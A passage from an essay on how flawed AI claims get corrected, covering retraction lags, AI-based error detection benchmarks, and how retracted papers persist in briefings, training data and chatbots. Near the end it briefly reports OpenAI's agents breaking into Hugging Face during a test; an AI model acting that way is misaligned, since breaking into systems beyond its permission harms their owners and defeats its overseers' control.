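
Oppenlaender measured the lag for 46,087 retractions by ten publishers between 1997 and early 2026. Five of the ten show how widely it varies:

| Publisher | Retractions | Median lag | Middle half of the lags |
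|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE | 10,094 | 41 days | 29–60 days |
| ACM | 354 | 189 days | 189 days throughout |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 558 days | 139–1,368 days |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 643 days | 264–1,400 days |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 1,568 days | 512–2,865 days |

Of the ten AI cases, only the ChatGPT meta-analysis was retracted by one of these publishers. Springer Nature took a little under a year to retract it, which is about half its median time and well within its usual range.

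The other cases don't show that AI companies correct themselves much faster than journals do. Oppenlaender counted only retractions, whereas Anthropic changed one phrase and OpenAI withdrew three papers out of 722. Recent claims also can't have long correction lags yet. By December 2026, the lag for a claim from April 2025 could be 20 months at most, while half of PLoS's retractions took more than four years. If errors in other AI papers from 2025 are found in 2029, the average lag for 2025 claims will rise.

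IEEE's 41 days is a poor standard for checking a disputed finding. Conference papers make up 98.4% of IEEE's retractions. Conferences publish papers in batches, so a publisher can screen a whole batch soon after it appears and retract many papers together. Oppenlaender credits IEEE's speed to a policy announced in 2019 of actively looking for bad papers. But most of IEEE's notices barely explain the cause, so readers can't tell whether it quickly found false results or removed papers for some simpler reason. The database attributes 44% of IEEE's retractions to misconduct, but nearly all of those are labeled "breach of policy by author", which doesn't specify what the author did.

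ACM's median of 189 days depends even more on batch retractions. Nearly all its retractions come from one case in 2021, when it retracted two whole sets of conference proceedings, so the median mostly reflects how long that case took.

Papers on COVID-19 may be a better comparison for AI claims, because they also appeared quickly and drew intense attention. Khurana, Uddin and Sharma (2024), in *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research*, studied 400 papers retracted by February 2024. Retraction came an average of eight months after publication, and about a fifth of the papers were retracted within one month. Like the AI cases, these papers were recent, so the sample leaves out slower retractions that were still to come.

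### Why some corrections took months

Outsiders could inspect the evidence in most of the cases that were corrected quickly. OpenAI published its proofs, programmers could run Sakana's kernels, and the GPT-4 paper came with the questions used to test the model. Correction took six months for the materials paper, whose data outsiders could not examine.

Three cases don't fit this explanation. Outsiders had no access to the records behind Anthropic's speed figure, yet the company corrected it in a day. The ransomware paper contained everything a reader needed to reject its headline figure, yet the paper stayed up for about seven months. Critics questioned the ChatGPT meta-analysis almost at once, using its own list of studies, but the retraction took eleven months. Open evidence helps people notice an error, but it doesn't make anyone correct it, and it helps only if the right people read the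 paper. The GPT-4 score spread across Twitter within a day or so, while specialists seem to have missed the ransomware paper for months.

A second explanation is that corrections are quick when one person or organisation can make them alone. In all six cases with lags under five weeks, whoever had made or published the claim also corrected it. Drori, for example, withdrew a preprint with 15 authors. The editor handling the meta-analysis, by contrast, had to write to authors who never replied. But three of the slow cases also had someone who could have acted alone. MIT Sloan could have taken down the ransomware paper on any day, Toner-Rodgers could have withdrawn his preprint, and Tesla could have deleted its film. Being able to act alone makes a fast correction possible, but the person or organisation must also be willing to make it.

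MIT announced its decision on the materials paper 131 days after Elkan's email, and much of that delay came from the need to investigate misconduct confidentially. Khurana and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. Retractions for fake or biased peer review took 15 months on average, nearly twice the overall figure, though that group included only 24 papers.

The other slow cases show no public sign of a misconduct inquiry, although Springer Nature may have held one privately. The GPT-4 paper is also a counterexample. Its co-authors' complaints about consent and permission could have taken a university committee months to investigate, but Drori withdrew the paper after nine days without waiting for a ruling.

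Corrections might also take longer when they are more embarrassing. Anthropic lost little by correcting a speed, while Toner-Rodgers stood to lose his paper and his reputation. Sakana is an exception, because it gave up its headline result within weeks. By then, outsiders had published their own timings, so denying the problem would have achieved little. Ten cases are too few to separate explanations that overlap this much, but the second explanation fits the quick corrections best.

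### What each check caught and missed

Peer reviewers saw the ChatGPT meta-analysis and, according to Toner-Rodgers, the materials paper, but stopped neither. Reviewers usually work from the manuscript, so they can miss invented data if the method looks sound. However, the table can't include reviewers' successes, because a paper they reject for a serious error seldom becomes a public case.

Reruns settled some disputes within days. Chowdhuri and colleagues reran GPT-4 on the coursework questions, programmers timed Sakana's kernels, and another programmer tried to compile Cursor's browser. But a rerun that uses the same faulty grader will repeat the error. Rerunning the GPT-4 paper's own procedure, for example, would probably have produced another perfect score. A rerun may also reveal a discrepancy without explaining it, as when Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and got less than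 half of OpenAI's score on FrontierMath.

Expert review caught errors in more of these cases than any other check. It can also be quick if someone organises it. The first round of First Proof, which exposed OpenAI's wrong proof, was informal, so the organisers set up a stricter second round. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten new problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 mathematicians to referee the 39 resulting proofs. At least two referees read each proof without knowing which system had written it. The organisers published the results on 10 June, nine days after testing ended.

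The referees often found that a proof covered the routine steps in great detail but treated the hardest one superficially. Some proofs cited papers that did not contain the claimed result, even though the academic teams' systems had tried to check their citations. Several solutions to one problem borrowed phrases and labels from an earlier paper by the person who set it, without citing that paper. For seven of the ten problems, the referees judged at least one proof to be essentially flawless or to need only minor revisions, and one of these proofs took a new approach that impressed them.

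This kind of reading is hard to scale. At the same ratio of referees to proofs, checking OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 555 specialists, and many of the manuscripts may be longer than the 12 pages allowed in First Proof. Experts also miss errors, as the physicists who supplied the problems for *TheoPhysEval* did when they wrote their own solutions.

Formal proof checking is the most reliable way to catch a broken step, but it works only in mathematics and only if someone has written the proof in a language such as Lean. OpenAI had not done this for the three papers it withdrew. Formal checking also doesn't catch missing credit or a formal statement that differs from the paper's main theorem.

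Institutions can get evidence that readers can't. METR's investigators, for example, read the records of OpenAI's agents. But institutions usually start investigating only after someone complains, and they may keep their findings secret. Both were true of MIT's inquiry into the materials paper.

Journalists got Google to confirm how it had made the Gemini video, publicized Elluswamy's testimony about Tesla and found inconsistencies between drafts of the materials paper. They have also spread errors, such as the drone story and Ars Technica's invented quotations. Scientific American's first report on First Proof sensibly warned that it was too soon to know how many problems AI had solved without human help. But it opened by declaring that AI "is not about to replace mathematicians", which nobody could have established from ten problems.

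### Can AI tools find errors in papers?

AI tools can read far more papers than human referees can, but some miss almost all the errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, usually with four errors per copy. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included misquoted sources, wrong numbers, faulty equations and contradictions. The researchers then gave the altered copies to AI reviewers, including their own system, Skepthical, which combines several models and checks equations and calculations with software.

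| AI reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence request | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence request | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence request | 11.9% | 11.1% |
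| OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on reviews | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Someone who hears only that "an AI checked the paper" learns very little, because the result depends heavily on the instructions and on whether the system carries out the checks available to it. The coding agent Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, even with detailed instructions. Skepthical, which always reads the cited papers, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. Reading the cited papers gave it no advantage in machine learning, probably because the models already knew that literature better.

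To measure false alarms, Zubeldia and colleagues also gave the systems copies with no planted errors and counted the share of objections that were clearly wrong. That share was below 10% for most systems but reached 22.7% for one model on the machine-learning papers. Objections to the mathematics were the least reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these mathematical objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Even when the rate is low, an author or editor still has many objections to check. Skepthical raised 106 objections to the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper. Only three were clearly false, but the rest included both real problems and points the judges could not settle.

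Readers have reason to treat Skepthical's own results with caution. AI models did most of the judging, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. The researchers used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide whether an objection to the mathematics was false, which may favour Skepthical. GPT-5.5 alone, with a shorter set of detailed instructions, found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors, almost as many as the whole Skepthical system. AI models also wrote the planted errors, which may be easier or harder to find than the ones scientists make.

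Open models have done much worse in tests. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) reports that two of them, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, found 12.1% of 145 verified errors when asked for an ordinary review. Telling them to verify the reviewed paper's claims raised this to 22.2%.

Other models flag nearly every article they check. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), researchers gave three open models the full text of articles from eight journals and asked whether each article contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90% of the articles in six of the journals. Some of the articles surely did contain errors, but these answers don't help an editor decide which ones to investigate.

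A good AI reviewer might have caught some of the errors in the ten cases, such as the ransomware paper's misused forecast or the impossible statistic in Toner-Rodgers's table. But it could not have told from the manuscript whether any company had run his experiment, because that required asking the companies.

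## Do corrections reach the people who relied on the claim?

A correction at the source helps people who go back to the source. Many people saw the claim in a briefing, a news story or a chatbot's answer, and they will keep relying on it unless somebody corrects those too.

### A withdrawn paper in two policy documents

On 27 March 2025, seven weeks before MIT disowned Toner-Rodgers's paper on materials discovery, the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) presented the paper's findings to the US Congress. The briefing compared them with two other studies, in which AI had most helped less experienced programmers and customer-support agents. In Toner-Rodgers's paper, AI had mainly helped scientists who were already productive. The briefing attributed the contrast to differences between the tools.

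The Congressional Research Service dated its revised briefing 16 May, the day of MIT's statement. It deleted the summary of the paper, rewrote the introduction to cover two studies, and added a note that named the paper and quoted MIT's warning. The rewriting mattered because the paper was the briefing's only evidence that AI might favour the strongest workers.

Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, had cited the paper on 1 April in her speech *The transformative power of AI* (Lagarde, 2025) to support the same point, that high performers gain disproportionately when AI assists with complex work. In July 2026 the bank's page for the speech still cited Toner-Rodgers in a footnote, with no warning. Lagarde had also cited studies of entrepreneurs and investors, so her argument still has support, though less than before. A speech is a record of what someone said, so the bank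 has a good reason not to rewrite it, but it could add a dated note to the footnote.

The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, hosts another copy of Lagarde's speech. In that copy and in the March briefing, the link to the paper leads to a file on Toner-Rodgers's website. A reader who followed either link would not see arXiv's withdrawal notice.

News organisations can publish a follow-up story. Stanford University's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists The Economist and the Wall Street Journal among the outlets that cited the paper, and both later reported that it had been discredited.

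### Half a million views and a quiet retraction

By May 2026 people had opened the ChatGPT meta-analysis 492,000 times, according to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Some people may have opened it more than once, and the retraction in April must have prompted some of the visits. The journal's site listed 270 citations, while Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026) gives more than 500, probably from a database that covers more publications. Wang and Fan had suggested that governments promote the use of ChatGPT in education, so some of the people who relied on the paper may have been policymakers.

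News of the retraction spread less widely. Riedman (2026), in *Retracted study claimed ChatGPT helps students learn*, called it "barely a whisper" and admitted missing it for a week despite following AI in education closely. Ben Williamson, an early critic of the paper, shared the news on Bluesky and LinkedIn, and American reporters approached him for comment, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Ben Williamson reflects on Springer Nature retracted paper on ChatGPT in education* (2026). A critic with a following may therefore have done more than the journal's notice to spread the news.

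The coverage introduced new errors. Government Technology first misidentified the journal as *Nature*, then corrected this in an editor's note. Riedman made the same mistake and also attributed the retraction to a list of criticisms, although the notice mentions only "discrepancies".

### A wrong speed that stayed in circulation

On the day of the correction, Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's new wording on the speed of Claude's requests. But eleven months later, in October 2026, SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Powered 90% of Chinese Espionage Campaign* still gave the old speed of thousands of requests per second. A page from the legal publisher LexisNexis also still gave it in February 2026, as did The AI Track's *Anthropic Reports Cyber-Espionage Campaign by Chinese State Group* in June.

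According to a note on The AI Track's page, AI helped draft the article and an editor confirmed all the facts. The editor may well have done so, since the speed in the article matched the one on Anthropic's page on the first day.

Anthropic can edit its own page but not SecurityWeek's, so any sentence copied there stays the same when the original changes. Each further copy adds another step. A correction would have to pass from Anthropic to the news site and then to the AI Incident Database to reach the news story there. An archive should preserve stories as they first appeared, but it can attach a correction note. If a summary doesn't link to the original, even a careful reader may not learn of a correction.

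These pages show that the wrong figure persists, but they don't show how common it is. Nobody drew a random sample of articles about the attack, and people looking for the old wording will find pages that contain it.

### Researchers keep citing retracted papers

Researchers have better numbers for journal articles. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew 400 papers at random from those retracted at least two years earlier and found 397 in OpenAlex, an open index of research. Of these, 212 (53%) had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after the retraction. The one-year gap should exclude most papers already being printed when the notice appeared. The typical retracted paper had only one such citation, and one paper received 637 of all 2,210.

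Citing a retracted paper can be harmless if the citation warns readers about the retraction, but few citations do. Hsiao and Schneider found that in open-access biomedical papers, only 5.4% of the passages that cited a retracted paper after its retraction mentioned the retraction, as summarised in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026). Gracia also tried to measure how citing papers used retracted work, but confirmed only 24 of the 28 citations needed to pass the quality check, mainly because publishers' websites blocked the software. None of the 24 mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Gracia reports them as individual cases, not as a rate.

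Retracted results can also enter systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that about 30% of the retracted papers in its sample had been cited by at least one systematic review. Plagiarism Today reports that Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, whose critique largely prompted the retraction of the ChatGPT meta-analysis, found a retracted study among those it had pooled.

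*Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* identified 1,330 retracted clinical trials and 847 systematic reviews that had used their data, then recalculated the reviews' averages without those trials. Removing them reversed the direction of the effect in 8.4% of the meta-analyses and changed the statistical significance in 16.0%, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*. Most results therefore changed in neither way, but only 5% of the affected reviews were corrected, so readers could not tell which results still held.

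Wikipedia is also slow to correct citations of retracted papers. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,181 such citations in the English edition. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a warning in the text. Editors took longer to fix citations of papers with many academic citations, perhaps because they hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative.

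### Retracted papers in AI models and search tools

Developers train language models on collections of scientific papers, and a retracted paper may enter a collection without its retraction notice. Gracia searched one public collection, peS2o, for 38,422 retracted papers and estimated that it contained 12,229 of them, nearly a third. For 115 of the 145 papers in a checked sample (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

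Gracia registered the methods in advance and reported where they failed. The first check of the matching rule found only 25 of 30 matches correct, too few to pass. Gracia kept the rule, tested it on 150 more cases, found 145 correct and reduced the total accordingly. The larger test makes the estimate credible despite the first check's failure. An attempt to count citations of retracted papers inside peS2o also failed, because only three of the 3,001 papers examined still included their reference lists.

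Not all of the 12,229 papers are false. Among the raw matches, notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% and falsified or fabricated data for 7%. Others involved plagiarism or duplicate publication, so their findings may be sound. Claude did all the reading and judging in the study, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool, so an independent repeat would be useful.

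It is also unclear how much these papers affect models' answers. In a related test on European Union law, Gracia compared a model trained on uncorrected legal texts with the model it was built from. The legal model preferred the uncorrected passage in 53.0% of pairs, and the original model did so in 54.6%, so the extra training did not produce the expected preference for errors.

Many models don't recognise retracted work. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 prominent retracted articles. The models wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. They rarely said that an unretracted article had been retracted.

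Web access and specialised software do not reliably solve the problem. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles between June and September 2025. For each article, they asked the tools for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the article itself, and then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

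| Tool | Articles with all five answers correct (of 15) | Retracted articles in topic overviews without a warning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three are sold specifically for research. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that the tools' databases may not receive regular updates on retractions, though the test could not confirm this. The scoring was strict, since one wrong answer out of five spoiled an article's result and calling a paper "controversial" counted as wrong. The tools have also changed since 2025, so the table is more useful as evidence that a research label doesn't guarantee reliable answers about retractions than as a ranking of current products.

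A tool can also use few retracted papers simply because it is bad at finding papers. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell articles. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok based 53 and DeepSeek based one. But ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the article behind a question, so DeepSeek's low number doesn't show that it knew about the retractions.

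### Do people change their minds when they hear?

Most people who learn of a retraction revise their beliefs, but often by less than they should. In an experiment reported in *Retractions*, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (2026) gave participants information and then withdrew some of it. Participants' beliefs did not fully return to where they would have been without the withdrawn information. Retractions also changed beliefs less than new information with the same implications did. An earlier version of the research, *Learning versus Unlearning*, put this difference at about one third.

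Participants also took longer to respond to retractions and made more mistakes, so Gonçalves and colleagues concluded that retractions are harder to reason about. Someone has to recall what the withdrawn information contributed and subtract it, instead of adding a new fact.

An experiment by Greitemeyer used a real retracted paper, which had claimed that being higher up makes people more helpful. *Enable people to identify science news based on retracted articles* (Yaqub, Kay and Goldwater, 2023) reports that people who learned the paper's data were fabricated believed the claim less than people who knew of the paper but not its retraction, but more than people who had never heard of the paper. Both differences were only just statistically significant (p = 0.043 and p = 0.045), so the result is weak on its own, though it agrees with the other experiment.

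A thorough explanation seems to work better. In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) presented invented news stories about COVID-19 to participants, explained in detail that the stories were false, and contacted 1,547 of them a week later. False beliefs had declined, and the stories' small effects on participants' health plans had disappeared. Springer Nature's vague notice on the ChatGPT meta-analysis did not give readers such a clear explanation.

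Who makes the correction may also matter. In three experiments, *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings* found that belief in a result fell sharply when the original journal published the refutation and the original authors acknowledged it. The 96 people in the first experiment only imagined this situation, so that experiment measured what they expected to believe.

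### Notes, flags and labels

Anthropic's edit note quotes the incorrect phrase, "thousands of requests per second," so someone who searches for it can find the note as well as the stories that copied the error. The Congressional Research Service's note names the discarded paper, so a reader who remembers the old briefing can work out what changed.

Automatic warnings spare readers from having to search for retractions. Reference managers such as Zotero and Mendeley can flag retracted papers in a researcher's library, and Crossmark, a button on many journal articles, shows whether the publisher has updated the article. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* recommends that authors check every cited paper with these tools, or in the Retraction Watch database, before submitting a manuscript. On Wikipedia, Shi and colleagues found that editors fixed citations sooner when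 a program called RetractionBot had flagged them. The study was observational, so the bot may not account for all of the difference.

A warning in a database helps only if people see it. OpenAlex marked 392 of the 397 papers in Gracia's citation sample as retracted, yet more than half had received late citations. These tools also depend on formal notices, so they would not alert anyone to a changed sentence on a company's web page.

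Labels can help AI models too. Gracia showed five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of European Union law and asked which one applied. Without labels, they chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. When each passage carried its date and the corrected one was marked as a correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time. The labels made the task easy, and Gracia did not test whether adding them to training data would have the same effect.

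*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on how they handle retractions:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

A report with 40 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, would score 0.975, even if its main conclusion depended on that paper.

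## What does the record leave out?

Warnings and labels can cover only the errors that someone has found and formally corrected. Nobody knows how many other AI claims are wrong, and a count of exposed errors is a poor guide to that number.

### From exposed errors to an error rate

Suppose people make N claims, a share w of them are wrong, and checkers catch a share d of the wrong ones. Then:

exposed errors = N·w·d

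OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 mathematical manuscripts after one day, which is 0.4%. But dividing exposed errors by claims gives w·d, not w. The two are equal only if checkers had already caught every error. If they had caught fewer, the true rate is higher:

| Share of errors caught in a day | Wrong manuscripts in total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6 | 0.8% |
| 10% | 30 | 4.2% |
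| 1% | 300 | 41.6% |

The bottom row is hard to believe, because Lean has confirmed the main theorem for about 250 of the results. The withdrawals alone give no reason to prefer one row over another, so 0.4% is a minimum based on known errors, not an estimate of the total error rate.

The number of failures also depends on what is counted. All three withdrawals came from one sign error, and the 722 manuscripts covered only 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported. The failures in OpenAI's announcement can therefore be counted as one mistake or three bad papers.

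Selection can also make AI claims look worse than they are. People tend to check claims that are famous or look suspicious. The three MIT students examined GPT-4's coursework score because it was perfect. Most of the claims people check could therefore be wrong even if most AI claims are not.

Estimating an error rate requires checking every claim in a defined set or a random sample of it. Epoch AI's finding that 42% of FrontierMath problems had errors gives a real rate because it comes from an audit of the benchmark's 350 problems. Referees could estimate a rate for OpenAI's manuscripts by reading 60 chosen at random. If they found three wrong, the estimate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. Even that wide range would be far more informative than the withdrawals.

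Counts of exposed errors are equally unreliable as a measure of change. Submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to more than 27,000 in 2025, according to *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025). If the number of papers grows tenfold while the error rate halves, and checkers catch the same share of errors, the number of exposed errors still rises fivefold.

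### Where errors leave no trace

Some publishers retract so few papers that their records are almost useless for estimating errors. Nearly all of ACM's retractions come from one episode in 2021. Oppenlaender found no ACM retractions for misconduct or plagiarism, and none for any reason before 2020, although ACM's digital library opened in 1997. Outside that episode, ACM has retracted about seven of some 626,000 works. At Elsevier's rate, the lowest of the ten publishers in the study, it would have retracted about 250. The comparison is rough because Elsevier publishes far more medical research. But IEEE, which is much more similar to ACM, has retracted papers for a wide range of reasons. ACM's archive of removed works is closed, so outsiders can't search it for the missing cases.

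Much of the field's peer-reviewed research appears at three conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Unlike journals, they have no permanent editorial board that can remove a flawed paper. NeurIPS (2026) lets authors make minor changes to a paper for a short time after the conference. It can revoke a paper's publication status if the authors broke its code of ethics, or if none of them came to present it. But according to Schaeffer and colleagues, nothing can compel authors to withdraw a paper that is merely wrong.

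Even a finding of misconduct may not reach readers. NeurIPS's *Academic Integrity in Research Paper Submissions and Reviews* (2024) provides for confidential investigations of falsified results. The listed sanctions include warnings, bans and reports to an employer. Retraction is not listed, though a general clause allows "other action(s)". NeurIPS could therefore punish an author without changing the paper.

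The rules for handling even obvious errors are unsettled. An independent analysis found at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers with a reference that an AI tool had apparently made up. NeurIPS treats invented citations as a breach of its code of conduct. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, reports that researchers were still debating in January 2026 whether to retract or correct such papers. An invented reference is one of the easiest errors to find, since anyone can search for the cited work. Peer reviewers missed these, which suggests that they also miss errors that take weeks to uncover.

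ICML has clearer rules, but they depend mostly on the authors. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* requires authors who find a significant error before final publication to tell the organisers and then correct or retract the paper. In 2025, authors could still retract an accepted paper after the deadline for final versions, according to ICML's answers to common questions. Once the paper is in the published proceedings, changing the PDF requires the volume editor's permission, according to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the problem when they write that the big conferences lack any way to attach a correction. ICML authors can ask for one, although a critic can't make them do so.

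ICLR allows researchers to comment publicly on submissions during review. Schaeffer and colleagues object that these comments reach few people and carry little weight. In the call for its 2026 blog-post track, ICLR acknowledged that competitive and noisy reviewing gives researchers an incentive to oversell their results.

The ACL Anthology, an archive of computational linguistics papers, accepts both revised papers and separate notices of errors. For a revision, it publishes a short summary of the changes, as *Requesting Corrections* explains. But the full conference volumes keep the original text, so someone who downloads a whole volume will still get the error.

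Some researchers don't bother to publish criticism because they have no good place to do so. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2024 paper on a new training method that supposedly beat the standard one. Another researcher found that the standard method had not been tuned properly, but reported this only on Twitter because the field would not value a publication about it. A paper on a method called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has publicly said that the first author's results could not be reproduced. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience, so these cases don't show how often errors stay hidden.

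### A proposal to publish refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that the big conferences create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers would submit critiques of published papers, including their own, and other specialists would review the critiques. The criticised researchers could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. The track would also cover papers whose experiments can be reproduced but whose conclusions don't follow from them.

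Reviewers would reject submissions that only dispute credit or pick at minor details. That rule could be hard to apply, because one of the proposal's own examples of a necessary critique is the complaint that a prize-winning ICML paper had repeated a result from eight years earlier.

Schaeffer and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal. One is that conferences already publish important critiques and have given one an award. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of other people's work, and that some have ties to the authors being criticised. Another objection is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope to prevent with strict standards and a right of reply.

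Refutations can also be wrong. Critics of a method for protecting image classifiers against deliberately misleading inputs reported that it did not work, then found errors in their own experiments and revised their claims. More careful reviewing would help, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that conferences don't have enough qualified reviewers.

Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in NeurIPS's position-paper track in 2025. A reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026, which opens in Sydney on 6 December, seems to be the closest any of the three conferences has come to adopting it. The track grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 by inviting researchers to repeat published experiments. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* describes the track as the challenge's first dedicated home inside a major machine-learning conference.

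The new track is much more limited than the proposal. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment. Papers must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and they do not appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. They may examine only work published since 2025, which excludes most of the examples in the proposal. NeurIPS has not promised to link each study to the paper it tested.

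The track accepts successful reproductions as well as failures, though, so in time it could show how many of the tested results held up, which a track for refutations alone could not. Researchers will still choose which papers to test, so the failure rate will not apply to all papers.

### Results from models nobody else can run

When a company publishes a result from a model it has not released, outsiders can't repeat the experiment. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten mathematical results from an internal version of Astra and published the proofs in Lean. It also released a model-written account of how each proof was developed, but kept the underlying reasoning records private. Willison thought this was a decent level of transparency but wanted to see the prompts.

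Anyone can check those theorems, but not how the model found them. Without the prompts, readers can't tell how much guidance OpenAI's staff gave it. OpenAI calculated the cost of each result using the prices of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell what they would have paid to use Astra. The public also doesn't learn about failed attempts unless the company reports them.

The released version of o3 scored much lower on FrontierMath than OpenAI had announced, but OpenAI had tested a different version, so the lower score could not prove the higher one wrong. Testing a released model may therefore fail to expose a false claim about an unreleased version.

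### When the sceptics were wrong

Claims that AI can't do something need the same checks as claims that it can. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. Many readers took this as proof that such models don't really reason.

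In one of the four puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be together. Alex Lawsen pointed out, in a reply written with Claude, that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's team had marked the models wrong for not solving these cases. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but this objection was correct.

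Apple's researchers still had other evidence. Models also failed on the three other puzzles, and one failed the river puzzle with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Giving models the method for solving another puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, did not help. The paper reported that models reasoned less on the hardest puzzles, even though they were well below their length limits. The impossible puzzles are a reason to discard some of the results, but not the whole study. The study tested models from early 2025, so it can't establish a permanent limit on AI.

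METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) needed an update more than a correction. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

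METR began a larger experiment later that year and described its problems in February 2026. Programmers who had taken part in the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because some programmers refused to join or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The people and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were therefore the most likely to be missing. These results don't show that the 2025 measurement was wrong, but it covered only early-2025 tools and a small group of experts, so people who quoted it a year later as a fact about AI in general were mistaken.

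Sometimes a pessimistic result is correct but rests on an unrealistic assumption. A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues helped popularise the idea that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on text and images made by earlier models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that Shumailov's team trained each new model only on the previous model's output, as if developers would throw away everything people had written. Later studies that mixed real and artificial data found little or no decline. Several of the critics worked on those studies, so they are not neutral, but their objection to the assumption is easy to check. A journal would have little reason to retract the original paper, because its conclusion does follow from the assumption.

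### False claims that later came true

Kevin Weil's October 2025 post about the Erdős problems was false when he wrote it. Within about a year, AI systems had solved problems that really were open, including the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked and certified its AI-written proof in November 2026. The story that spread in 2023 about an AI drone attacking its operator was also false, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face during a test.

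The later events don't make the earlier claims true. Weil's post was about ten particular problems that people had already solved. The drone story was presented as an account of a particular simulation, but that simulation never took place. Anyone who believed either claim had bad evidence for it, even if they also correctly expected something similar to happen eventually.

It would have been just as wrong to treat the corrections as evidence that AI would never solve an open problem. Weil misunderstood what a website meant by "open", and he could have made that mistake whether AI was one year or 30 years away from solving one. Once the post was withdrawn, readers should have gone back to whatever they believed before seeing it.

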